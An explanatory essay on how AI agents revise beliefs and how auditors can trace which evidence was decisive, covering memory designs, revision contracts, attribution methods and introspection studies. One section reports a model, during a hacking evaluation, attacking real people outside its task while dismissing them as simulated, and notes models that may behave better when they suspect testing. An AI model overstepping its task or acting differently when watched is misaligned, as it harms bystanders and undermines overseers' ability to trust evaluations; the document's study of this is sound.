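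All seven usually accepted the new information and ended up with consistent beliefs. They were worse at limiting their changes to what was necessary. They often added beliefs that did not follow, as if the agent had read the downgrade entry and concluded that she was about to cancel. They also often gave up unrelated beliefs, as if the agent now doubted her email address.

When several revisions followed one another, the models held on to withdrawn information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

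An external memory prevents some of these mistakes. Adding an entry about the customer's plan does not erase the one for her email address. But a model still has to identify when a new message is relevant to an old entry, and someone has to decide how much the message should change the belief.

### The Belief Engine

One option is to let ordinary code revise the belief and then tell the model the result. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, do this for simulated debates. Each debater argues about one proposition, such as "We should introduce compulsory voting", and has a stance between −1 (fully against) and +1 (fully in favour). The program handles each new message in five steps:

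1. **Extract.** A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks each as for or against the proposition. Anecdotes and rhetorical questions count too.
2. **Judge.** Each claim gets a strength from 0 to 1, either from a language model or from a classifier trained on people's ratings of arguments. If a claim closely resembles an active one on the same side, only the stronger of the two remains active.
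3. **Store.** The program saves each claim with its side, strength and source. It archives the weaker duplicates instead of deleting them.
4. **Update.** It recalculates the stance from the active claims.
5. **Respond.** It converts the stance into one of ten instructions about how strongly to argue. The model then writes a reply from this instruction, the strongest stored claims on each side and the recent dialogue.

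The update uses log-odds:

L = Σ p · ln(1 + sγ)

S = 2σ(L) − 1, where σ(L) = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Here p is +1 for a supporting claim and −1 for an opposing one, and s is the strength of the claim. The factor γ is the "anchoring" a for the seed arguments that a debater starts with, and the "uptake" u for any later claim. L is the debater's log-odds and σ(L) is the corresponding credence, so the stance S is the credence rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

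Suppose that a debater starts with two supporting arguments of strength 0.8, with anchoring 1:

L = 2 × ln 1.8 = 1.176, so S = 0.53

The opponent then makes one argument of strength 0.9. If uptake is 1, the stance falls by half:

L = 1.176 − ln 1.9 = 0.534, so S = 0.26

If uptake is 0.2, it barely moves:

L = 1.176 − ln 1.18 = 1.010, so S = 0.47

An auditor can see which argument changed the stance, by how much, and that the second debater's stance changed less only because of its uptake setting. With most agents, she would have only the transcript, where a debater that has accepted an argument can look the same as one that is echoing its opponent or has drifted out of its role.

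### Does the engine control what the agent says?

Yang and colleagues first checked that GPT-4o-mini expresses the stance it is given. For each of ten propositions, they set the stance to 21 values, had the model write three responses at each value, and asked another model to rate the responses without seeing the setting. The ratings and settings had a correlation of 0.96.

They then varied the two controls, uptake and anchoring, in 15-round debates about compulsory voting against an opponent with a fixed set of counter-arguments. In the uptake tests, all debaters began at about +0.93. GPT-4o-mini ended at +0.81 with uptake at 0.2 and at −0.49 with uptake at 1. Two smaller models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, ended almost entirely opposed with uptake at 1. Raising anchoring from 0.2 to 1 had the opposite effect, moving GPT-4o-mini's final stance from −0.37 to +0.80.

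These tests used an earlier version of the program. When a stronger argument replaced a similar weaker one, that version archived the weaker one but left its effect on the stance in place. The active arguments then no longer added up to the stance, and nobody could reconstruct from the final record how the stance had changed. The current version recalculates the stance from the active arguments each time.

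In another experiment, pairs of agents began at +0.75 and −0.75 and debated for 15 rounds. With the Belief Engine, they ended 0.53 apart on average, compared with 1.12 when the researchers only asked the model to reconsider its stance after each message, and 1.02 when they also added retrieved arguments to the prompt. The engine had the smallest gap on all five topics. However, five topics is a small sample, and a smaller gap does not show that the agents reasoned better.

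The size of these movements depends heavily on how the first step divides up a message. In one test, the extractor found an average of 6.3 claims per message. Storing them separately, rather than as one record, reduced the final gap by 1.09, more than half of the scale. This is unsurprising because, at an uptake of 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds by 1.17 for one record of strength 0.85 and by about 2.6 for six. The program does guard against plain repetition, and the stance stayed the same when the researchers fed it an equivalent claim three or five times. But a speaker who spreads one point over six differently worded claims may still have more influence than one who makes it once.

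The strength scores are another weak point. On 100 arguments that people had rated for quality, the extractor nearly always identified the right side, but the strengths assigned by a language model barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09). The classifier's correlation was 0.72, but on the kind of data used to train it. Even an accurate quality rating measures how good an argument seems to people, not how much more likely the evidence would be if the proposition were true than if it were false.

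### Replaying 2,495 people

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the rule describes how people change their minds. They used DEBATE, a collection of online discussions among Americans in groups of four. Participants privately reported an opinion on one of 107 topics, exchanged posts and chat messages about it, and then privately reported their opinion again. For each of 2,495 participants, the program started from the person's first opinion and processed the messages that person had received. The researchers compared the program's final stance with the person's final opinion. They chose values for uptake and anchoring on one part of the data and measured the errors on another.

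| Group | Number | Error if one predicts no change | Error of the Belief Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.466 |
| Moved with the evidence they received | 542 | 0.718 | 0.395 |
| Moved against it | 400 | 0.737 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0.000 | 0.006 |

(The errors are root-mean-square errors on the scale from −1 to 1. Another 174 people moved after receiving weak or mixed evidence.)

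Across all participants, the rule reduced the error by only about 5 percent. The large improvement for people who moved with the evidence is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers could identify these people only after seeing their final opinions. More than half of the participants did not change their answer, and 400 moved against the arguments they had received, for reasons that the extracted arguments do not capture.

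The replay also gives a good reason to record each revision and not just the final credence. For 958 participants, the researchers found two different pairs of settings that ended at the same stance after the same evidence. In 869 of these cases, the two paths were at least 0.2 apart at some point. Someone who saw only the final figure could not tell a stubborn agent with a weak starting opinion from a responsive one with a strong starting opinion.

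In all these experiments, the belief is a number that a program calculates and passes to the model. Yang and colleagues state that it shows how their rule works, not how a model or a person would form beliefs on their own.

### Opinions and competing hypotheses

Hindsight, a memory system for agents, keeps facts apart from opinions. It has separate parts for facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, neutral summaries of people and things, and the agent's opinions. Each opinion is stored with its text, a confidence and the date the agent formed it. For example, an agent might hold the opinion "Python is better for data science" with confidence 0.85. Supporting or contradicting evidence changes the confidence.

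Developers can also give a Hindsight agent a personality by setting its scepticism, literalism and empathy on scales from 1 to 5 and choosing how strongly these affect its reasoning. Two agents may then form different opinions from the same facts, so an auditor trying to explain an opinion would need the settings as well as the evidence. In tests, Hindsight raised a small open model's accuracy from 39 to 84 percent on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. This is strong evidence that the memory as a whole is useful, but it does not show that the agent's confidence in an opinion rises and falls as the evidence warrants.

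In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built and tested BeliefMem, a memory system that stores several competing explanations instead of one conclusion. Their example is an agent whose calls to an online service keep timing out. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed, so the agent would avoid it and never find out that it was only busy. BeliefMem would keep both explanations, each with a probability, and show them to the agent the next time the matter came up.

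When an observation supports a stored explanation, BeliefMem raises its probability p by this rule, where Δ is the strength of the new evidence:

new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

For example, two independent pieces of evidence of strength 0.7 give a score of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If an observation supports a rival explanation, the program lowers the original explanation's score to 0.25 and archives the previous value. The scores of competing explanations need not add up to 1, and Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

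Agents with BeliefMem succeeded 60 percent of the time on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, compared with 54 percent for the best alternative and 22 percent for agents without memory. The lead was smaller on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, where BeliefMem with GPT-4o-mini scored 42.4 against 41.0 for the best published result of Mem0, a widely used memory system. BeliefMem was also nearly twice as good at correcting false beliefs researchers had planted as a memory that stores single conclusions.

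It is harder to say how much of this comes from keeping alternative explanations. When Liao and colleagues replaced the competing explanations with single conclusions, the LoCoMo score fell from 42.4 to 22.6. But Mem0, which they class as storing single conclusions, scores about 41 according to its developers and 35 in their rerun. Their single-conclusion version was evidently a poor example of such a memory, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the probabilities.

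### Contracts that decide in advance what counts

All of these systems will change a belief in response to anything that looks like evidence. In *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, Alqithami (2026) proposes that the designer write a contract beforehand stating which kinds of evidence may change a belief, and by how much. A separate program, the router, holds the belief and enforces the contract. Each time the router accepts a revision, it stores a certificate that names the rule and the evidence that satisfied it.

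In Alqithami's example, an agent gives a news claim a 0.6 chance of being true. Another agent writes that "Everyone agrees it is False" but offers no evidence. No rule applies, so the router falls back on a default, which moves the credence a tenth of the way towards 0.5, to 0.59. The agent has become slightly less sure but has not changed sides, and under this contract no number of such messages could make it do so. Later, a verified source contradicts the claim. The contract says to divide the odds by four, which gives

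0.59 / (0.59 + 4 × 0.41) ≈ 0.26

The agent now believes that the claim is false, and the certificate identifies the source responsible.

Alqithami first applied the idea to 3,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered alone and then again after seeing other agents' answers and reflecting on them. Its accuracy fell from 72.4 percent to 69.8 percent. The other agents' answers came without evidence, so the contract restored GPT-4o's first answer every time, which brought accuracy back to 72.4 percent. This undid 327 changes from right to wrong, but also 249 from wrong to right.

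The second test allowed real evidence. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judged whether 200 scientific claims were supported, contradicted or undecided:

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| No evidence, no pressure | 49.0% |
| Retrieved passages, no pressure | 61.5% |
| Retrieved passages, with messages pressing for a particular answer | 33.5% |
| The same, with a contract | 53.0% |

The contract undid much of the damage from the pressure. However, its improvement over the model's unaided first answers was small enough to be due to chance, and the model did better with the passages alone and without pressure. The main weakness was the program that decided whether a passage supported a claim, because its verdicts were right only half the time. As a result, 20 of the 51 revisions that the router accepted led to wrong answers. All 20 met the contract's conditions, so a valid certificate shows that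 the agent followed the rule but doesn't show that its answer is correct.

### One piece of evidence under four rules

The designs differ a great deal in how far they let a single piece of evidence move a belief. Take the agent at the moment of the refund, with a credence of 0.96 that the customer is on the annual plan, and suppose that it now reads the downgrade entry:

| Rule | Credence afterwards |
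|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, if the entry is 200 times as likely for someone off the annual plan | 0.12 |
| BeliefMem | 0.25 |
| A contract that divides the odds by four | 0.87 |
| Belief Engine, with strength and uptake both 1 | 0.93 |

With strength and uptake no higher than 1, the Belief Engine can at most double or halve the odds for each argument. That may be reasonable in a debate about compulsory voting, where no single argument should settle the matter. In the refund example, the agent's confidence would stay above its threshold of 0.9, so it would still pay the refund. BeliefMem gets close to the right answer in this case, but its reduction does not depend on the strength of the new evidence, so its confidence would also drop to 0.25 if the customer wrote only that she might be on the monthly plan.

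A contract fits the refund desk best, since its designer can specify a factor of 200 for billing entries and a factor of two for customers' messages. The designer has to know these factors, which the company could estimate from its past cases by counting how often each kind of evidence turned out to be right. In any of these systems, a precise credence in the record partly reflects choices someone made before the agent saw any evidence, so the record should include the rule and its settings.

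### Evidence that only looks independent

Rules about evidence can also fail when several sources share one error. Alqithami simulated groups of agents that received five reports from five different issuers, each with a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Under a contract that required three matching reports, the agents were right 92 percent of the time if the errors were independent. If all five reports were right or wrong together, the agents were right 84 percent of the time, little better than the 80 percent accuracy of a single report. Requiring all five reports to match did not help against shared errors. When errors were independent, it cut accuracy to 51 percent, because the agents rarely received five matching reports and so kept their mistaken first opinions.

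Such agreement can also be deliberate. Li and colleagues describe an online auction in which a seller controls a group of bidding agents. A buyer sees many apparently separate bidders and infers that the item is valuable, although nobody has provided any new information about it. The update firewall in their design is meant to check whether sources are independent and whether a message relies on evidence or on pressure. It limits or rejects a revision when the evidence is weak and the signs of manipulation are strong. At the refund desk, it should stop a message with no proof of an annual plan, only the claim that a loyal customer would never have to wait for her money.

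A contract with suitable rules would also stop that message, since the message contains no verified evidence. The firewall is meant to catch more, including true statements used to mislead, but someone has to teach it to recognise manipulation, and it may reject honest customers who are upset. Li and colleagues tested their filter only as a prototype. Their wider design, which would also track how beliefs spread through groups of agents, is still a proposal.

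### What the law requires

European law does not require any of these designs. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation in use. A company whose agent has an append-only memory would record many revisions anyway, because adding an entry is itself an event. But a company that overwrote its agent's notes could probably comply if it logged enough of what the agent received and did.

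## How can one tell which evidence was decisive?

The calculation identifies the January note as decisive in the mistaken refund, but it only measures how strongly the note supported the agent's belief. The agent may have paid for another reason, such as a tendency to pay anyone who writes politely. An investigator needs separate methods to find out what supported a belief and what caused it. Wang and colleagues point out that two runs of an agent can have identical records of support even though the agent worked differently in each.

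### Weighing evidence in decibans

The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, called the strength of support the weight of evidence. It is based on the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The usual unit is the deciban (dB):

weight in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor)

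This is the log-odds scale in different units. A Bayes factor of 10 is 10 decibans, a factor of 2 is about 3, and evidence equally likely either way has a weight of 0. The January note, with a factor of 9, weighs 9.5 decibans in favour of the annual plan. The downgrade entry, with a factor of 200 in the other direction, weighs 23 decibans against it.

Suppose the company discovers several mistaken refunds and suspects that a software update caused them. An engineer starts with a credence of 0.2 and will undo the update if her credence rises above 0.5. She finds three pieces of evidence, which are independent given whether the update is to blame:

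| Evidence | Bayes factor | Weight | Credence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistakes became common the day after the update | 6 | +7.78 dB | 0.27 |
| Another company reports similar trouble after the same update | 3 | +4.77 dB | 0.43 |
| One of the mistaken refunds seems to be older than the update | 0.5 | −3.01 dB | 0.82 |

A credence of 0.2 means odds of 0.25, or −6.02 decibans, and the threshold of 0.5 is at 0. The total is

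−6.02 + 7.78 + 4.77 − 3.01 = 3.52 dB

which is a credence of 0.69, so she undoes the update. Without either of the first two findings, her credence would have stayed below 0.5, so each of them is decisive. The old refund is not, because without it she would only have been more confident.

Which evidence was decisive depends on the threshold for acting. If the update were hard to undo and the engineer wanted a credence of 0.75 before undoing it, she would leave it in place at 0.69. The old refund would then be the only decisive evidence, because without it she would have reached 0.82 and undone the update.

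### When either piece would have been enough

Suppose the engineer has only two pieces of evidence, each with a factor of 6. Together they raise her credence from 0.2 to 0.9. If she loses either one, her credence is still 0.6 and she still undoes the update. Neither piece is decisive by the removal test, even though she would have no reason to act if she lost both. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

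One method is to remove evidence in groups and record the smallest groups whose removal would reverse the conclusion. If either of two findings alone would be enough to support the conclusion, the entry would name them together. The number of groups grows quickly, though. Twenty pieces of evidence form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Another remedy is to share the credit. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group, and the same method works for evidence. The method adds the pieces one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much each changes the result. A piece's Shapley value is the average of its changes. In the engineer's case, whichever finding comes first raises her credence by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6, and the second raises it by 0.3. Each therefore gets (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.35, and the two shares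 add up to the whole rise of 0.7. Removing one piece at a time would have credited each with only 0.3.

Each finding's share depends on the quantity being divided. On the log-odds scale, independent evidence adds the same amount in any order, so each finding's Shapley value is its weight, 7.78 decibans. If the quantity is instead a score of 1 for a credence above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, each finding gets one half.

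In the earlier example with three findings, the Shapley values for crossing the threshold are 5/6 for the timing of the mistakes, 1/3 for the other company's report and −1/6 for the old refund. Removing either of the first two findings would have prevented the crossing, but the timing gets more credit because it would have been enough on its own if the engineer had not known about the old refund.

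However, Shapley values cannot replace the removal test. If two findings each have a factor of 3, one alone would bring the engineer only to 0.43 and both together to 0.69, so she needs both. Each gets half the credit, just as when either finding would have been enough. Someone who sees only the shares therefore cannot tell whether the conclusion would hold without one of the sources, which is usually what an auditor wants to know.

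Calculating exact Shapley values requires the result for every possible subset of the evidence, which means eight subsets for three pieces but 1,048,576 for twenty. A computer can do this in seconds if a formula gives each result, but it is impractical if each subset requires a new run of a language model. The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders in which the evidence could be added. With 200 orders of twenty pieces, this takes about 4,000 runs, and more if the model's answers vary from run to run.

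### Running the agent again without the note

To find out what caused the refund, the company has to experiment on the agent. It can restore the agent to its state on 14 May, delete the January note from its memory, and see whether the agent still pays. Since a language model may act differently on the same input, one run with the note and one without it are not enough. If the agent pays in 46 of 50 runs with the note and in 41 of 50 without it, the difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance. The company would need roughly 175 runs of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

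The result also depends on what replaces the note. If the memory is empty, the agent may become cautious because it found nothing, regardless of what the note contained. A note of similar length about something else is a better comparison because it leaves the form of the input unchanged. Changing "annual plan" to "monthly plan" in the note is a different test. If the agent then refuses the refund, it evidently takes the note's content into account, but it might still have paid with no note at all.

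The company also has to start the replay early enough. By the time the agent called the payment tool, it may already have written "she is on the annual plan" in its reasoning, so deleting the note then would still leave that information in the prompt. The note may also have had its main effect earlier, by making the agent think it didn't need to open the billing system. A replay that starts just before the payment cannot reveal this, because the billing entry is missing from the prompt with or without the note.

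### Tracing an answer to parts of the prompt

A single answer can be tested with less computation. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the probability that a model would generate exactly the response it gave, given a context and a question. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, so anyone with access to them can compute it with and without a given sentence in the context, instead of sampling many answers. The method does this for random selections of the context's sentences, then fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences were present, and uses each sentence's coefficient as its score. Later methods avoid most of the reruns by learning to predict such scores from the model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes at each step.

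For the refund desk, such scores would be a quick way to find the sentences worth testing. A linear formula can't represent that either of two notes would have been enough, so it gives each part of the credit. The scores also apply only to the response's exact wording. If the agent wrote "I have refunded $84", a sentence that made it mention the amount could score highly even if it didn't affect the decision to pay. Because the scores cover a single response, they also don't measure how the note affected which files the agent opened.

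### How models respond to scientific evidence

Removal and attribution measure how much a piece of evidence moved a model, but not whether it moved the model by the right amount. Judging that requires many cases in which the truth is known. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) assembled 96,000 training cases from three areas of biology: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Each case has a hypothesis that a real experiment tested, such as that a given drug lowers a given gene's activity in a given type of cell. Half of the hypotheses were true according to these experiments. Without seeing the result of that experiment, the model reads up to 16 results from others, some closely related and some irrelevant,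 and states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

For 256 test cases in each area, the researchers asked the model for the probability with no evidence, then again after adding each result, up to 16 results. The change in log-odds at each step, in decibans, is the weight the model effectively gave the new result.

Given one true and one false hypothesis, strong models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5) would rank the true one higher about three times in four. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth) were no better than those from always answering 0.5. The models usually raised their probabilities after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones.

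The models' updates were too large, however. If a model's updates are the right size, the odds that a hypothesis is true should be 5 decibans higher when the model has updated by 5 decibans than when it started from the same credence and barely updated. Igoe and colleagues summarise this comparison as a slope, which is 1 for updates of the right size and below 1 for updates that are too large. Every model's slope was below 1. The small open model Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. Ibis0, a version of Qwen3 that the team trained on the benchmark, reached 0.89, and the two frontier models fell in between.

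Part of this apparent overreaction comes from sampling each probability only once. Random variation between samples looks like a reaction to evidence and pushes the slope towards zero. But the slope was still only 0.41 for one version of Ibis0, a classifier that outputs a number directly and so has no such variation. The figure of 0.89 also needs a qualification, because it excludes the 68 percent of steps in which that version of Ibis0 left its probability unchanged.

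The classifier also made the most accurate forecasts of all the models. An agent's final credences can therefore be good even when it gives individual pieces of evidence the wrong weight, so accurate conclusions in a belief record don't guarantee that its "decisive evidence" entries are correct.

Models also weighted results differently than biologists did. On the drug data, all of them gave too little weight to results for other drugs with the same mechanism, and Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries than to specific measurements. Even the version of Ibis0 that best matched the experts' ranking correlated with it at only 0.18 to 0.37.

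### Does the order matter, and do the weights add up?

The engineer's calculation assumed that the order of the evidence makes no difference and that the weights can be added. Igoe and colleagues tested whether models behave this way. To test order, they placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among otherwise neutral results. To test addition, they took a supporting result and made an opposing one by reversing the direction of the effect. They measured the weight of each alone and of the two together, averaged over both orders, and compared the joint weight with the sum of the separate weights.

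| Model | Extra effect of a result when it comes first | Gap between joint weight and sum |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 dB | 0.26 dB |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 dB | 1.55 dB |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 dB | 2.87 dB |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 dB | 7.54 dB |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 dB | 0.98 dB |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 dB | 0.94 dB |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 dB | 4.16 dB |

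The order of the evidence hardly matters for the frontier models, since a shift of 0.27 decibans moves a credence of 0.50 only to about 0.52. Departures from additivity are larger. Claude Opus 5's 1.55 decibans would move the same credence to 0.59, and the 7.54 decibans of Qwen3 without reasoning would move it to 0.85. A belief record that lists a separate weight for each piece of evidence would fairly summarize GPT-5.6 Sol's beliefs in this test but would be misleading for Qwen3 without reasoning.

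Some of the gap may be reasonable, though. Two reports that agree in every detail except the direction of the effect are not independent, and a careful reader might conclude that one of them contains a mistake and ignore both. The test also covers only conflicting evidence, so it doesn't show how models combine two results that support the same conclusion, which is where overdetermination and double counting arise.

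The same measurements can help an agent decide what to look up next. Igoe and colleagues calculated how much the result of each unrevealed experiment could be expected to reduce uncertainty. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 bits when they asked a model to choose. In the refund case, an agent that made this calculation before paying would probably have opened the billing system.

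### Beliefs that come from training

Some beliefs have no source in the prompt. Text in its training data may lead the refund agent to assume that customers seldom change plans mid-year, and the company then has no note to delete. The company can still measure the combined effect of training by asking the agent for its credence before it has seen any evidence, as Igoe and colleagues did. That credence gives the starting point for the record but does not identify which training documents produced it.

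The direct way to test whether a document was decisive would be to retrain the model without it, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use the model's gradients, which describe how small changes in its weights affect its answers, to calculate how much the probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more or less in training.

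These estimates have serious limits. Slightly changing a document's importance is not the same as removing it, and the calculation relies on simplifying assumptions that large neural networks do not satisfy well. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, so even retraining would not give one definite answer. Overdetermination is a bigger problem here than in a prompt, because a common belief may rest on thousands of documents, none of which matters individually. A company that rents its model from a developer also usually has neither the training data nor the weights. For most beliefs that come from training, the accurate provenance entry is therefore "training, source unknown".

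It is easier to check whether a model has benefited from seeing particular material in training. Some of the results Ibis0 was asked to predict had appeared as background evidence in its training or validation cases. When Igoe and colleagues excluded the affected test cases, its average Brier score changed by at most 0.005. Models that had never trained on the benchmark also did better on these cases than on the rest, so the cases were mostly just easier. The data on genes that cancer cells need were the only area where the trained models did better on the affected cases while the untrained ones did worse. This could be memorisation, but it accounted for only about 0.004 of the score in that area.

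### A replay in which the facts made no difference

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people who had nothing to do with it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had described these people as characters in the exercise. If it acted because it believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

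Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with replays. They took a summary of the model's work up to just before it acted and added statements that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world. In separate runs, they asked the model about its target instead of letting it continue.

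After about four additions, the model usually answered that going on would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it went on in every observed run, even with 16 additions. With a further section telling it outright not to act, it went on in only 3 of 25 runs. The facts about the target were thus decisive for what the model said when asked but had no visible effect on what it did, whereas the prohibition usually stopped it. A belief record compiled from its answers would have shown a revision that did not change its behavior.

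This does not prove that the model acted against its own belief. While working on the task, it often still maintained that its target was simulated, so the additions may have changed its view only in the separate conversations. In other runs, it did not consider possible harm.

The reasons it gave often had no value as evidence. For example, it inferred that whoever ran a software project was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human who uses such assistants would be just as likely to have this file, so its weight is 0 decibans. They listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

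One weakness of replays is that the model may notice them. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved much better than earlier Claude models, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected that someone was testing its conduct.

Anthropic also ran replays, and the figures in Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) suggest that the timing of evidence matters. When researchers put a warning about harm to real people into the model's notes before the harmful conduct began, the share of runs in which it began fell from 83 to 13 percent. Once it had begun, the model stopped unprompted in 2 percent of runs, and explicit evidence that the people were real raised this only to 5 percent. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had come to believe,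 from its own progress notes, that its approach was already approved. The early warning and the later evidence were different texts, so timing may not account for the whole difference. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to insert identical evidence at several points in the same task.

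## Can a model truthfully report why its belief changed?

The easiest belief record to produce is one that the agent writes itself. After the mistaken refund, the company could ask the agent why it paid, and the agent might answer that it believed the customer was on the annual plan because of the January note. Asking takes far less work than the 350 or so runs of a replay experiment. But the agent could arrive at this answer in two ways. It might have a self-model, a representation of its own states, abilities and tendencies, that captured how the note affected its belief. Or it might see a memory search followed by a payment in the conversation and infer the likeliest explanation, as people often do when they explain their own actions. In that case, another model could have given the same answer after reading the event log, so the company would have learned nothing new by asking the agent.

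### What a true self-report requires

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. In the refund case they would be:

- **Accuracy.** The note really did raise the agent's credence.
- **Grounding.** If something else had raised it, the agent would have given a different answer. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but not grounded, because it learned the phrase in training.
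- **Internality.** The belief affects the report inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the state as its own before putting it into words. If someone stimulates a network so that it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may have had an impulse to produce the word without recognising anything about itself.

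An investigator mainly needs accuracy and grounding. A report inferred from the conversation can be accurate, but it will be wrong when the conversation is misleading, for example if the agent would have paid anyone who wrote politely.

Researchers therefore test for privileged access, meaning information a model has about its own states that an outside observer with the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a test that models failed, in which researchers asked them to estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words. Whatever the real setting, models usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a "factual" one. A different model guessed the temperature just as well from the same prompt and sentence.

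### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to make the same predictions from data about the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information that its behaviour alone does not reveal.

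In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept this as evidence of privileged access but point out that the model may have simulated itself. It could run the hypothetical situation through its own network and read off the result, without representing any of its states as such. Even that would be useful for a belief record, because an agent that correctly predicted it would have refused the refund without the January note would have identified the decisive evidence. However, it would be simulating itself as it is now, with the customer's whole case in its prompt, rather than as it was at 10:03 on 14 May.

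Other comparisons are less favourable. Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical. Each model's judgements matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-reports in that study. But it also cites a finding that models need much less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model.

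*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with how they behaved. The descriptions were stable, with reliabilities of 0.8 to 0.95, but they fitted other models about as well as the model that gave them. So if a company asks its agent ten times how it decides on refunds and gets ten consistent answers, it may have learned only what language models in general tend to say about refunds.

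The closest experiment to a "decisive evidence" entry is one by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues describe. Plunkett's team trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for several features, then asked the models for those weights. The models reported them accurately, and could not have guessed them from the question because they were random. But the models may have stored the weights as general facts about themselves during training. A refund agent with this ability could correctly report that it usually gives old notes a lot of weight, but wrongly report that it did so in a case where it ignored them.

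### Concepts inserted into a model's activations

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state is. So in 2025, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, created the state himself. For each of 50 words, he recorded a Claude model's activations in response to "Tell me about" that word and subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its activations, added one of these patterns while it answered, and asked whether it noticed anything.

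A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, said that it noticed an injected thought, identified the concept, and detected the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition was needed because the model could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials when the pattern was injected at the best strength, in a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the patterns also did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

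The failures are more relevant to an auditor. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Very strong injections made its answers incoherent. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection. A company that questions its agent about a refund doesn't know which influence to mention, so it is in a similar position.

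In another test, Lindsey wrote an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier internal states and not just the text, as a truthful account of a past decision would require.

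### Noticing that something is odd

Lindsey's trials don't show what the model was detecting. The model's state was unusual exactly when he had injected a concept, so a model that could only detect that something was odd would have done equally well at detecting injections. Singh and colleagues added trials that used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without altering its activations. Four models with public weights often reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's models because only Anthropic can modify those models' activations.

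A general sense that something is odd would be of little use for a belief record. For example, nothing unusual happened when the refund agent read "annual plan" in an old note.

Later work nevertheless supports a causal link between a model's states and its reports. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept into a model during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the transcript was the same with and without the injection. With some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. The researchers think the injected representation persisted and later processing used it, which would not require a special faculty for self-monitoring. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found that manipulating a model's internal states changed its reports when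 the visible text stayed the same.

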